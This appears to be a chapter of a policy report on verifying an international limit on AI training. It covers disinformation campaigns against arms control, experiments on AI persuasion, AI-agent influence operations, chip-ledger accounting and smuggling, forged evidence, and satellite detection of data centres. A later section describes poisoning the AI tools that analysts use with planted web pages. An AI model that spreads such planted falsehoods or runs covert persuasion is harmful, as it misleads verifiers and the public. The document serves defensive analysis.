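In June 1977 the Washington Post revealed that the United States was preparing to build the neutron bomb, a new kind of nuclear warhead for use in Europe. It would release more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, so it could kill Soviet tank crews with less damage to nearby towns. According to Kerr, in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, the Soviet Union responded with a massive covert propaganda campaign, using media outlets and front organisations (groups that looked independent but served Moscow) to shift opinion and encourage protests in Europe and the United States. In April 1978 President Carter postponed production.

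Kerr, a researcher at the National Defense University in Washington, lists changing American decisions among the aims of the campaign but does not measure the campaign's effect. Even without Soviet prompting, many Europeans disliked a nuclear weapon designed for use on their soil. The West German government also refused to take the warheads unless another country on the continent did too. Nobody can say what Carter would have done without the Soviet campaign. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered production after all, though the warheads stayed in the United States.

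An influence campaign may be able to stop a treaty more easily than a weapon, because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the US Senate. Gamberini, in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, points out that a third country that disliked an agreement could try to sway American opinion, and that small shifts could decide a close vote. If 68 of 100 senators planned to vote for a treaty, a campaign would have to change only two votes to defeat it. Gamberini presents this as a risk and cites no treaty that a foreign campaign has defeated.

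### Rival stories about Douma

On 7 April 2018, during the Syrian civil war, gas cylinders fell on two residential buildings in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts the death toll at 40 to 70. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent a team that reached Syria on 14 April but did not enter Douma until 21 April. By then Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town, and officials attributed the delay to security.

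Official Syrian and Russian accounts and state media had already begun to spread contradictory explanations. Some denied that an attack had happened, while others blamed jihadists for it. A reader who believed neither story could still conclude that nobody knew the truth, which also helped the Syrian government.

CSIS cites an Atlantic Council count of 487,000 Twitter posts about Douma between 10 and 16 April. Six of the ten most shared came from supporters of the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, and CSIS takes this as a sign that disinformation dominated the conversation. Ten posts are weak evidence for that, and sharing a post does not prove that anyone believed it. CSIS also says that mainstream news coverage kept the campaign's impact small at first. More convincingly, it argues that websites continued to spread false accounts in the following months, after newspapers had turned to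 other stories. The OPCW's final report, which found evidence of chlorine but none of nerve agents, came out on 1 March 2019, almost eleven months after the attack.

Bellingcat, which investigates using public photographs and videos, answered some of the false stories much sooner. It tentatively concluded that a helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped a chlorine cylinder. OPCW investigators named the same base in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

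On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four members of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then dealing with Douma and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England, so the GRU could have been seeking information on either case. Kerr regards the attempt as an example of how hacking can support a disinformation campaign against investigators.

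From October 2019, WikiLeaks published internal documents in which two OPCW inspectors disputed the official findings. The leak cast doubt on the organisation's work, as the hackers may have hoped to do. An investigation for the OPCW concluded that both inspectors had misrepresented their part in the inquiry and deliberately breached confidentiality. The organisation stood by its report, but claims of a cover-up had reached the mainstream press.

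CSIS presents this episode as part of Russian disinformation. Russia used the leak, but no public evidence shows that either inspector worked for Russia. Experts can honestly disagree about a difficult case. When their disagreement leaks from a confidential process, it looks like something the organisation wanted to hide, and a hostile government can exploit it even if it did nothing to create the disagreement.

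Other governments strengthened the inspectorate despite the campaign. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, China and Syria were among those opposed.

### Accusations about Ukrainian laboratories

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funds work to make Ukrainian laboratories safer and help them detect outbreaks. Russia had long claimed that such laboratories were developing biological weapons, and it revived the claim before invading Ukraine. The Russian and Chinese foreign ministers expressed concern about American "military biological activities" in October 2021, and Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping expressed similar concern on 4 February 2022, three weeks before the invasion. In March the general in charge of Russia's biological defence troops said that one American aim was probably to create agents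 that would infect particular ethnic groups.

CSIS finds that the story spread most effectively once American commentators such as Tucker Carlson picked it up. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency responded with fact sheets and videos, but fewer people shared them. The agency was also poorly placed to rebut the story because it was the one being accused.

Russia also pursued the charge through official channels. It held an informal session of the UN Security Council on 6 April. On 29 June it asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets members raise concerns about compliance. The consultations ran from 26 August into September and ended without formal conclusions. Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI and asked for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia on the request on 2 November, while the United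 States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained.

The convention's lack of inspectors protected the Soviet Union after the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, but in 2022 it hurt the accused, because no standing inspectorate could visit the Ukrainian laboratories and report what was there. Russia lost the vote but made the convention's members spend months on the accusation. CSIS plausibly argues that the campaign undermined trust in the convention, but it does not measure that trust.

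### Secret proof of a banned missile

The INF Treaty's inspections had long since ended when American officials began to suspect Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, so they had to rely on their own intelligence. They raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department publicly declared a violation. It did not explain how it knew, because doing so could have exposed its sources.

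Russian officials at first denied that the missile existed. By 2017, after the United States had identified it as the 9M729, they acknowledged the missile but said its range was within the legal limit. CSIS reports that they often treated the lack of American proof as evidence that Russia was complying. They also accused the United States of more numerous violations, pointing to its missile-defence site in Romania. The charge about Romania had some substance, since the launchers there resemble those from which American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the Romanian version lacked the equipment to fire them.

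On 30 November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the US case that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. That argument was hard for the public to follow, and by then Russia had been telling its simpler story for more than four years.

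NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in breach of the INF Treaty four days after Coats spoke. A year earlier the alliance had mentioned only "serious concerns". The timing suggests that his disclosure helped, but the United States had also shared evidence with its allies in private and announced that it meant to leave the treaty, which it did on 2 August 2019. CSIS says Russian disinformation influenced the treaty's collapse, but the missile alone seems enough to explain it. Russia's denials more likely gave it time to deploy the missile.

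In the disputes over Douma, the laboratories and the 9M729, other governments' votes and declarations went against Russia. Officials with access to intelligence may be harder to mislead than the public, though many also had political reasons for siding against Russia. The campaigns may have done more to delay decisions and confuse voters, but CSIS acknowledges that such effects are hard to establish. Researchers can count posts and shares, but to measure an effect on policy they would need to know what a government would have done without the campaign.

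### How persuasive AI systems are

Experiments can measure persuasion more directly because researchers can randomly assign who receives a message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat in which the model argued for it. Models instructed only to be persuasive moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those instructed to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

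A government would not need the largest models to influence opinion. A model with 8 billion weights moved opinion by about 6 points, and by about 9 when a second model chose the most promising of at least twelve draft replies at each turn. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of the far larger GPT-4o. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

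| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

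Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign just before a treaty vote would need to change opinions for only a few days. Influencing opinion throughout a dispute like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which lasted six years, would take many conversations, though AI makes it easy to repeat them.

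The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, while a stranger on social media can ignore a 294-word reply. The experiments also did not involve officials judging whether a country had broken a treaty.

### Influence operations run with AI

Governments have begun using AI for the routine work of these campaigns. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a New York Times report from September 2026, describes hundreds of AI agents that opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and drew nearly 80,000 followers. The report relies largely on unnamed officials and researchers, and a follower count does not measure persuasion. According to News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the campaigns were relatively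 crude.

Influence campaigns that use AI agents could be harder to detect. Platforms usually find coordinated accounts by their similar behavior, but *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that AI agents could pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), simulated agents coordinated without communicating, but there were only 50 of them. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. Both studies measured effects on simulated users, so they do not show how much real people would be influenced.

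The more successful recent campaigns used real people and institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes Russian and Iranian campaigns that used the company's models. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. The operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. One event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to respond publicly, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign the second-highest rating on a scale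 of impact, its first rating that high.

The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under seven invented names. OpenAI found that false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. It also caught the Russian operators asking ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, so an operation's own reports are poor evidence of its success.

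A front organization could be especially useful in a technical dispute, where readers look to experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Russia-linked research institute, built with ChatGPT, that listed real experts without their consent. Its posts reached few people.

Chatbots can also pass on false stories to people who never see the original post. After a Russia-linked fake video accused a candidate for the US Senate of misconduct in October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, by former CIA officer Vinci, warns of deliberate attempts to feed chatbots such stories. According to figures it cites from NewsGuard,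 which tracks false news, one pro-Russian network published 3.6 million stories in 2024, and chatbots regularly repeated its claims.

### Covert campaigns about data centres

Covert campaigns about AI data centres already exist. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans, wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and posted them with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. That finding is more credible because OpenAI had reason to overstate the campaign's effect, since it needs data centres and a related network had attacked it by name.

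In August the social media platform X reported a similar effort. Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?* reports that X identified about 200,000 accounts in an investigation of suspected Chinese influence operations, and that about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. The figures come from an Axios report (Walker, 2026) with a much stronger headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*.

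Many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons. In early August, a University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Mint found that 61% did not want new ones in their area. Alethea, a company that tracks influence campaigns, had also found Russian, Chinese and Iranian material on the subject. But *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) shows that most of this material repeated accurate American reporting. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, a commentary from the Washington think tank AEI, nevertheless used OpenAI's report to call China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate.

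Such exaggeration can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, said the organisers of local protests were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

None of these reports describes a covert campaign about a limit on AI training or the inspectors who would check it. The known campaigns target American data centres and, if they had worked, would have slowed construction only in the United States. They are good evidence that operators in China are interested in AI infrastructure, but only weak evidence about how China's government would behave under an agreement binding both countries.

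### What an attack on a training limit could look like

We can only infer how these methods would be used against a training limit. Inspectors would be easy to portray as spies, because their access could expose a host's secrets. A government could also steal an inspectorate's files, which would contain arguments about error margins, and publish the passages that express the most doubt. The leaked disagreement about Douma concerned physical objects that the public could see in photographs. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a workload was training or inference.

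Rival explanations would also be easy to supply. An operator could attribute unexplained activity to a surge in customers, scientific computing or faulty meters, all of which happen. Suppose a council is 80% sure of a violation after reading an inspection report. If it hears rival accounts and comes to believe that innocent work produces the same signs three times as often as it had thought, its confidence should fall to 57%. The accounts don't have to agree with each other. Forged logs could make one of them more convincing, but offering many possible explanations might be enough.

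A country under suspicion could file complaints of its own, as Russia did over the Ukrainian laboratories. American companies run many large data centres, so accusations against them would be easy to make and slow to check. False complaints would also use up inspections. In the earlier example of ten data centres and three random visits, diverting one visit to another country would cut the chance of detection from 30% to 20%, enough to make cheating worthwhile. Inspectors could limit this by reserving some random visits that could not be diverted to investigate complaints.

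A covert campaign could also attack the treaty in Congress, for example by calling the limit a surrender to China or claiming that China was already cheating. But a government that intended to cheat might prefer to support the treaty and campaign only against intrusive inspections. It could repeat what American companies worried about their secrets had said and present it as the view of independent experts. The companies' worry would still be genuine, and officials who dismissed it as foreign propaganda could miss a real flaw in the inspection rules. If they had no evidence of who was behind the campaign, they would also be making O'Leary's mistake.

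## Declarations, public records and forged documents

An operator accused of a banned training run can offer many innocent explanations, but its chips will have left a paper trail long before the accusation. Someone sold them, shipped them, constructed a building for them and arranged the power. A verifier could compare the records of these steps with what the country has declared. Many of these records are public and cost little to collect, but people write them, usually for other purposes, and can falsify them.

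### What the records contain

Chip makers' accounts show roughly how many chips they have sold, and customs forms show what crossed a border. Building permits give an address, an owner and a plan. Power contracts and grid operators' forecasts show how much electricity a site is expected to need.

In the United States, data centre operators normally need an air pollution permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit lists the generators' number and capacity. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maps large AI data centres, uses these permits to estimate how much power a site will draw. This method is getting less reliable because the largest sites increasingly have far less backup power than they use at their peak.

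Records become much more useful when an analyst can compare them with something physical. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted the cooling towers in an aerial picture, measured their fans and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the same building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

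144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

To understate the building's size, the company would have had to falsify the permit and disguise the towers as well. Epoch found six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and estimates based on them put each building's power between 139 and 190 megawatts. Some sources reported the power directly, while others gave the number of chips or showed cooling equipment, so a single false document could not have made them all agree.

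Customs records are much cruder. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that reported imports and domestic production together account for only half of the chips the United States uses. Many of the others enter the country inside servers, phones and cars, and the customs form lists only the finished product. The categories are also too broad to isolate AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for all processors and controllers as a stand-in, and that code covers both an Nvidia H100 and the controller in a washing machine.

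If developers also declared their training runs, inspectors would have an account of what the chips were doing and could check whether its numbers fit together. Suppose a developer declares a model with 20 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens with 1,000 H100s for 29 days. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the run needed 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the chips could have done 10^24. The declaration therefore leaves about three quarters of the compute unexplained. The developer may have had breakdowns, run failed experiments or trained something else, and inspectors would need other evidence to find out where the compute went.

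### How far open counting gets

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, uses Epoch's figures to show how much an outsider can learn without anyone's cooperation. The figures count AI chips in H100-equivalents, so one of Google's newer chips counts as 2.3. Of a total of 20.2 million, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and had located facilities holding about 15%.

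The 15% is also based on an earlier, smaller total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that in late 2025 there were about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites and roughly 15 million worldwide. That 2.5 million would be 12% of 20.2 million.

Tracing owners is easier than finding sites because a few companies buy most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the tracked compute at the end of 2025. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 1.12 million were sold to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million are listed under "other". Most of the "other" owners are probably not hiding. According to Epoch AI, they include dozens of smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. One of them, CoreWeave, runs 850 megawatts of data centres.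 Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further tracing, which nobody has done yet, would identify the owners of much of this compute and leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The figure of 15.7 million is also less certain than it sounds, since nobody traced individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' reported spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom, so Epoch raised it to about 13%. This reasoning is sensible, but most estimates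 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range whose top is about twice the bottom, so a verifier could not use them to notice that 5,000 chips were missing.

The owner of compute may also not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) began to estimate how much compute five leading developers use, which is closer to what verifiers of a training limit would need to know.

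The search for sites has advanced quickly. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A few days earlier, Epoch AI had listed 99 sites. The five largest had a combined 4.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the total for all 13 sites listed a year before.

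Much of the remaining compute is in smaller buildings. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch acknowledges missing many sites below 100 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 77,000 H100s and perform 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 240 times the level at which the Scher draft bans training. A count based on open sources can therefore miss important sites even if their owners have not tried to hide them.

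It also works much better in the United States than in China. Most of Epoch's sites are American, partly because local governments there usually put permits online. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Researchers have had to estimate China's total indirectly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries two methods, adding up the chips China could have obtained and working out how many its AI models would need. Agreement between two such different methods would be stronger evidence than another count of the same sales. But a verifier with only a national total would not know which buildings to visit.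 Chinese officials can read American permits online, so an agreement that relied on public records would expose the United States far more than China.

### Chips that went to the wrong buyer

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have had to get chips past sellers, customs officers and auditors, and the resulting prosecutions are the best evidence of how chip records fail.

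In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people over exports to China that included 400 Nvidia A100 chips. The buyer on paper was a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never dealt in property. They also alleged fake contracts and false customs papers. In another case, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 H100s in that case. Training on that many chips would reach the amount of compute banned by the Scher draft in about 16 days.

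The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed most of them to brokers who moved them to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for auditors to find, and that the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. An auditor who compared the company's purchases with its floor space and electricity contract would have had good reason to ask questions, even if every invoice was in order.

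Such a comparison has raised doubts about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

The alleged smuggling cases listed by Epoch total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though courts had tested few of the allegations when Epoch published the list in April 2026. Epoch estimates the true total at 660,000, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two calculations, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on the number of dealers inside China and how much they sell. These gave similar totals, 530,000 and 700,000,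 but both depend on guesses about unobserved activity. For the first, Epoch assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. It considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

Smuggled chips also distort the count of chips by owner. Epoch leaves them out of its main figure for China, and Nvidia would have recorded them as sales to customers elsewhere. If most of them were counted under "other", they would make up about a fifth of that category.

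These cases happened under controls that China never accepted. Reselling restricted chips is legal there, so the authorities had no reason to stop the dealers or share records of them. Under an agreement, China would have promised to keep such records. Smuggling would be much harder if the government kept that promise, but a government that wanted to cheat could use the same front companies and might protect them.

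### The Niger documents

People can also forge evidence of a violation that never happened. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome forged documents about a supposed deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. An Italian intelligence service had already sent other governments reports based on the same story, so analysts in Washington had seen what looked like several signs of a deal. A State Department analyst noticed that a stamp on the documents looked odd, but no one followed this up properly. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

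The IAEA asked for the evidence and received the documents in early February 2003. Jacques Baute, who led its nuclear inspections in Iraq, began checking names and dates with an internet search engine. A letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited a constitution from 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. One was stamped as received before the date written on it. The agency then compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the format and signatures did not match. On 7 March, thirteen days before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic".

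Baute needed only the documents and some independent facts about Niger. Governments that had held the papers for months could have made the same checks. The delay mattered because the claim had by then appeared in speeches and official reports, whose audiences could not see the evidence behind it. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring an accuser to give inspectors the underlying document as soon as it makes a formal accusation.

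A forger today would probably avoid these mistakes, since an AI model can look up the minister and the constitution in seconds. Inventing a transaction that fits other people's records is harder. The uranium mines in Niger belonged to consortiums with French, Japanese and Spanish partners, and several companies would have had to overlook the disappearance of 500 tons, well over a tenth of the country's yearly output. A forged invoice for 10,000 AI chips would run into the same difficulty if inspectors could check it with the factory, the shipping company and the bank.

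### Altered pictures

A satellite picture looks more objective than a letter, but it is also a file that someone supplies. In July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Four days later Russia's defence ministry showed satellite pictures that seemed to place Ukrainian missile launchers away from their base on the day of the attack. Bellingcat compared patches of vegetation and bare soil with commercial pictures of the same places and concluded that the Russian ones were weeks older than their labels. It then bought a picture that a commercial satellite had taken on the day itself, and this did not match the Russian version either. (Bellingcat also argued from compression patterns in the image files, which some image specialists considered unreliable.)

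That November, Russian state television broadcast a supposed satellite picture of a fighter jet firing at the airliner. Within hours, people online found that parts of the scene came from an old Google Earth image. In both cases the proof came from a picture that someone else had kept. A forger can now use AI to generate a scene without copying an existing picture, so there may be no source to find. An independent picture of the same place on the same day would still expose the forgery.

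Inspectors should therefore obtain images directly from the satellite operator and store regular pictures of important sites before any dispute begins. They should do the same with permits and company statements, which an office or firm can later edit or remove from its website. They should also keep each original file, with a note of when it came and from whom, so that investigators can run tests devised later.

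### When AI tools do the reading

Epoch uses AI tools to search permit databases and find company statements. Any verifier with thousands of sites to check would probably do the same. A forger could then mislead an analyst by publishing a false web page that the AI tool accepts as real and includes in the analyst's summary.

The best-known measurements come from NewsGuard, which tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false Russian claims about Ukraine about a third of the time, according to an opinion article from CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The pro-Russian network that published millions of stories in 2024 used 150 websites in 46 languages, and the article argues that AI systems mistake this repetition for agreement between sources. NewsGuard's rate should not be applied to ordinary questions, because the test used falsehoods that NewsGuard already knew were circulating.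 NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a data feed to protect AI systems from such falsehoods. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI tools are wrong about data-centre records.

Verification might be an easy target for false pages, though. Thousands of honest articles discuss the war in Ukraine, but perhaps only two or three pages mention a particular warehouse, so a few false ones could dominate the search results. If five AI tools then gave the same answer, an analyst might treat them as five separate reports when they all relied on one planted page.

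Kerr recommends vetting the sources behind important intelligence for this kind of poisoning. Analysts could use AI to find a document, but would then get the original from the office that issued it and read it themselves. They should treat a claim as only a lead until they find the original. This would slow the work down, but the documents that decide a real dispute are likely to be few enough for people to read.

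### Balancing the chips

An accountant can discover missing goods without knowing who took them, and the IAEA audits nuclear material on the same principle. For chips, inspectors would compare their own count with this sum:

expected stock = opening stock + received − shipped out − scrapped.

Nuclear material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error, so nuclear material accounts seldom balance exactly. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so in principle every chip could be accounted for.

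Take an invented operator that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 50,000 from a factory and scraps 2,000. It should have 148,000 left. Suppose it secretly sends 5,000 of the new chips to an undeclared site. Those would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Inspectors will find only 143,000 chips, so the operator falsifies its ledger to show that it received 45,000. Its own books now balance perfectly:

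100,000 + 45,000 − 2,000 = 143,000.

The factory's ledger still shows 50,000, so the inspectors find the difference when they compare the two. If the factory falsifies its ledger as well, they find nothing wrong.

| | Factory: chips shipped | Operator: chips received | Inspectors' count | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 50,000 | 50,000 | 148,000 | 0 |
| Operator lies | 50,000 | 45,000 | 143,000 | 5,000 |
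| Both lie | 45,000 | 45,000 | 143,000 | 0 |

Random checks of serial numbers would not help in the bottom row, because the hidden chips are not on any list. The inspectors need sales records from a supplier that was not part of the plot. Suppose each chip contains six stacks of memory, and the memory maker sold the factory 306,000 stacks. The factory actually made 50,000 chips, which used 300,000 stacks, and it spoiled the other 6,000, or about 2%. If it claims to have made only 45,000 chips, it has to explain what happened to 36,000 stacks. Saying they were spoiled would imply a spoilage rate of almost 12%, which would look suspicious in a factory that normally spoils 2%.

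Losses are the easiest entry to falsify in such accounts. The operator could have left its receipts alone and claimed to have scrapped 7,000 chips instead of 2,000, and both ledgers would have matched. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips or watch their destruction, as they did with missiles under the INF Treaty.

The real supply chain is well suited to this kind of check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of how much memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. These estimates are too rough to reveal 5,000 chips, but the suppliers' own records could be precise enough.

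Comparing records works best when the people who keep them have different interests. An American customs officer has good reason to count chips going to China, and a Chinese one has little reason to help the United States exaggerate the number. A commercial seller is less dependable because it profits from the sale, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly worked for the seller. Domestic production is the hardest case. When Huawei makes chips in China and sells them to Chinese companies, the factory, the shipper and the buyer all answer to one government, which could order them to agree on a false number. China would face much the same problem with American chips that never left the United States. Inspectors would have to count chips that stay in the country where they are made as they leave the factory.

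### What a registry can add

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include financial intelligence, which might have exposed the front companies sooner. No international chip registry exists yet, but the tools to protect one are old and well understood.

Each chip would enter the registry at the factory under its serial number. Whenever it changed hands, the sender and receiver would both digitally sign a new entry. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each new entry would contain a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the entry before it, and an independent clock would stamp the time. If someone changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Both governments would keep copies, so neither could replace the whole record without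 the other being able to detect it. Kerr suggests combining signed records with sensors, and hopes this could reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

Under such a system, a forger could not have produced the Niger letters without stealing the ministry's key. But a signature proves only who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since. The lying operator and factory in the example could both have signed for 45,000 chips, and the registry would have preserved the false number. The signed entries would still have committed them to that number on the day of the shipment, so they could not have changed it after learning what the memory maker had told inspectors. Logs made by the chips might one day also record what each chip was doing.

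Any mistake in the registry's opening stock would also carry over into later accounts. In its first declaration to the IAEA in 1992, North Korea left out plutonium it had already separated, and careful accounting afterwards would not have revealed it. An AI registry would start with more than 20 million H100-equivalents already sold. If the first declarations missed 1% of them, over 200,000 would remain unrecorded, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under four hours.

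## Finding hidden data centres from physical signs

Unregistered chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph the building and its power and cooling equipment, and an electricity company can see the demand on its meters, so a monitor can look for a hidden cluster without knowing who bought the chips. The search works best for very large sites, because a small one looks much like any other commercial building.

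### What a large site gives away

Construction is the easiest stage to see. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and install the cooling and electrical equipment last. Satellite images taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of servers will stand. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from plan to opening, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst.

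Finished data halls and warehouses are both large buildings with flat, pale roofs, so analysts tell them apart by what surrounds them. Warehouses have lorries and loading bays, while data centres usually have rows of backup diesel generators and a substation, an open yard of transformers and steel frames that brings in power from the grid. Some sites also generate their own electricity with gas turbines, which have round exhaust stacks. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, have fans several feet across. Most of this equipment is visible in commercial satellite images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground.

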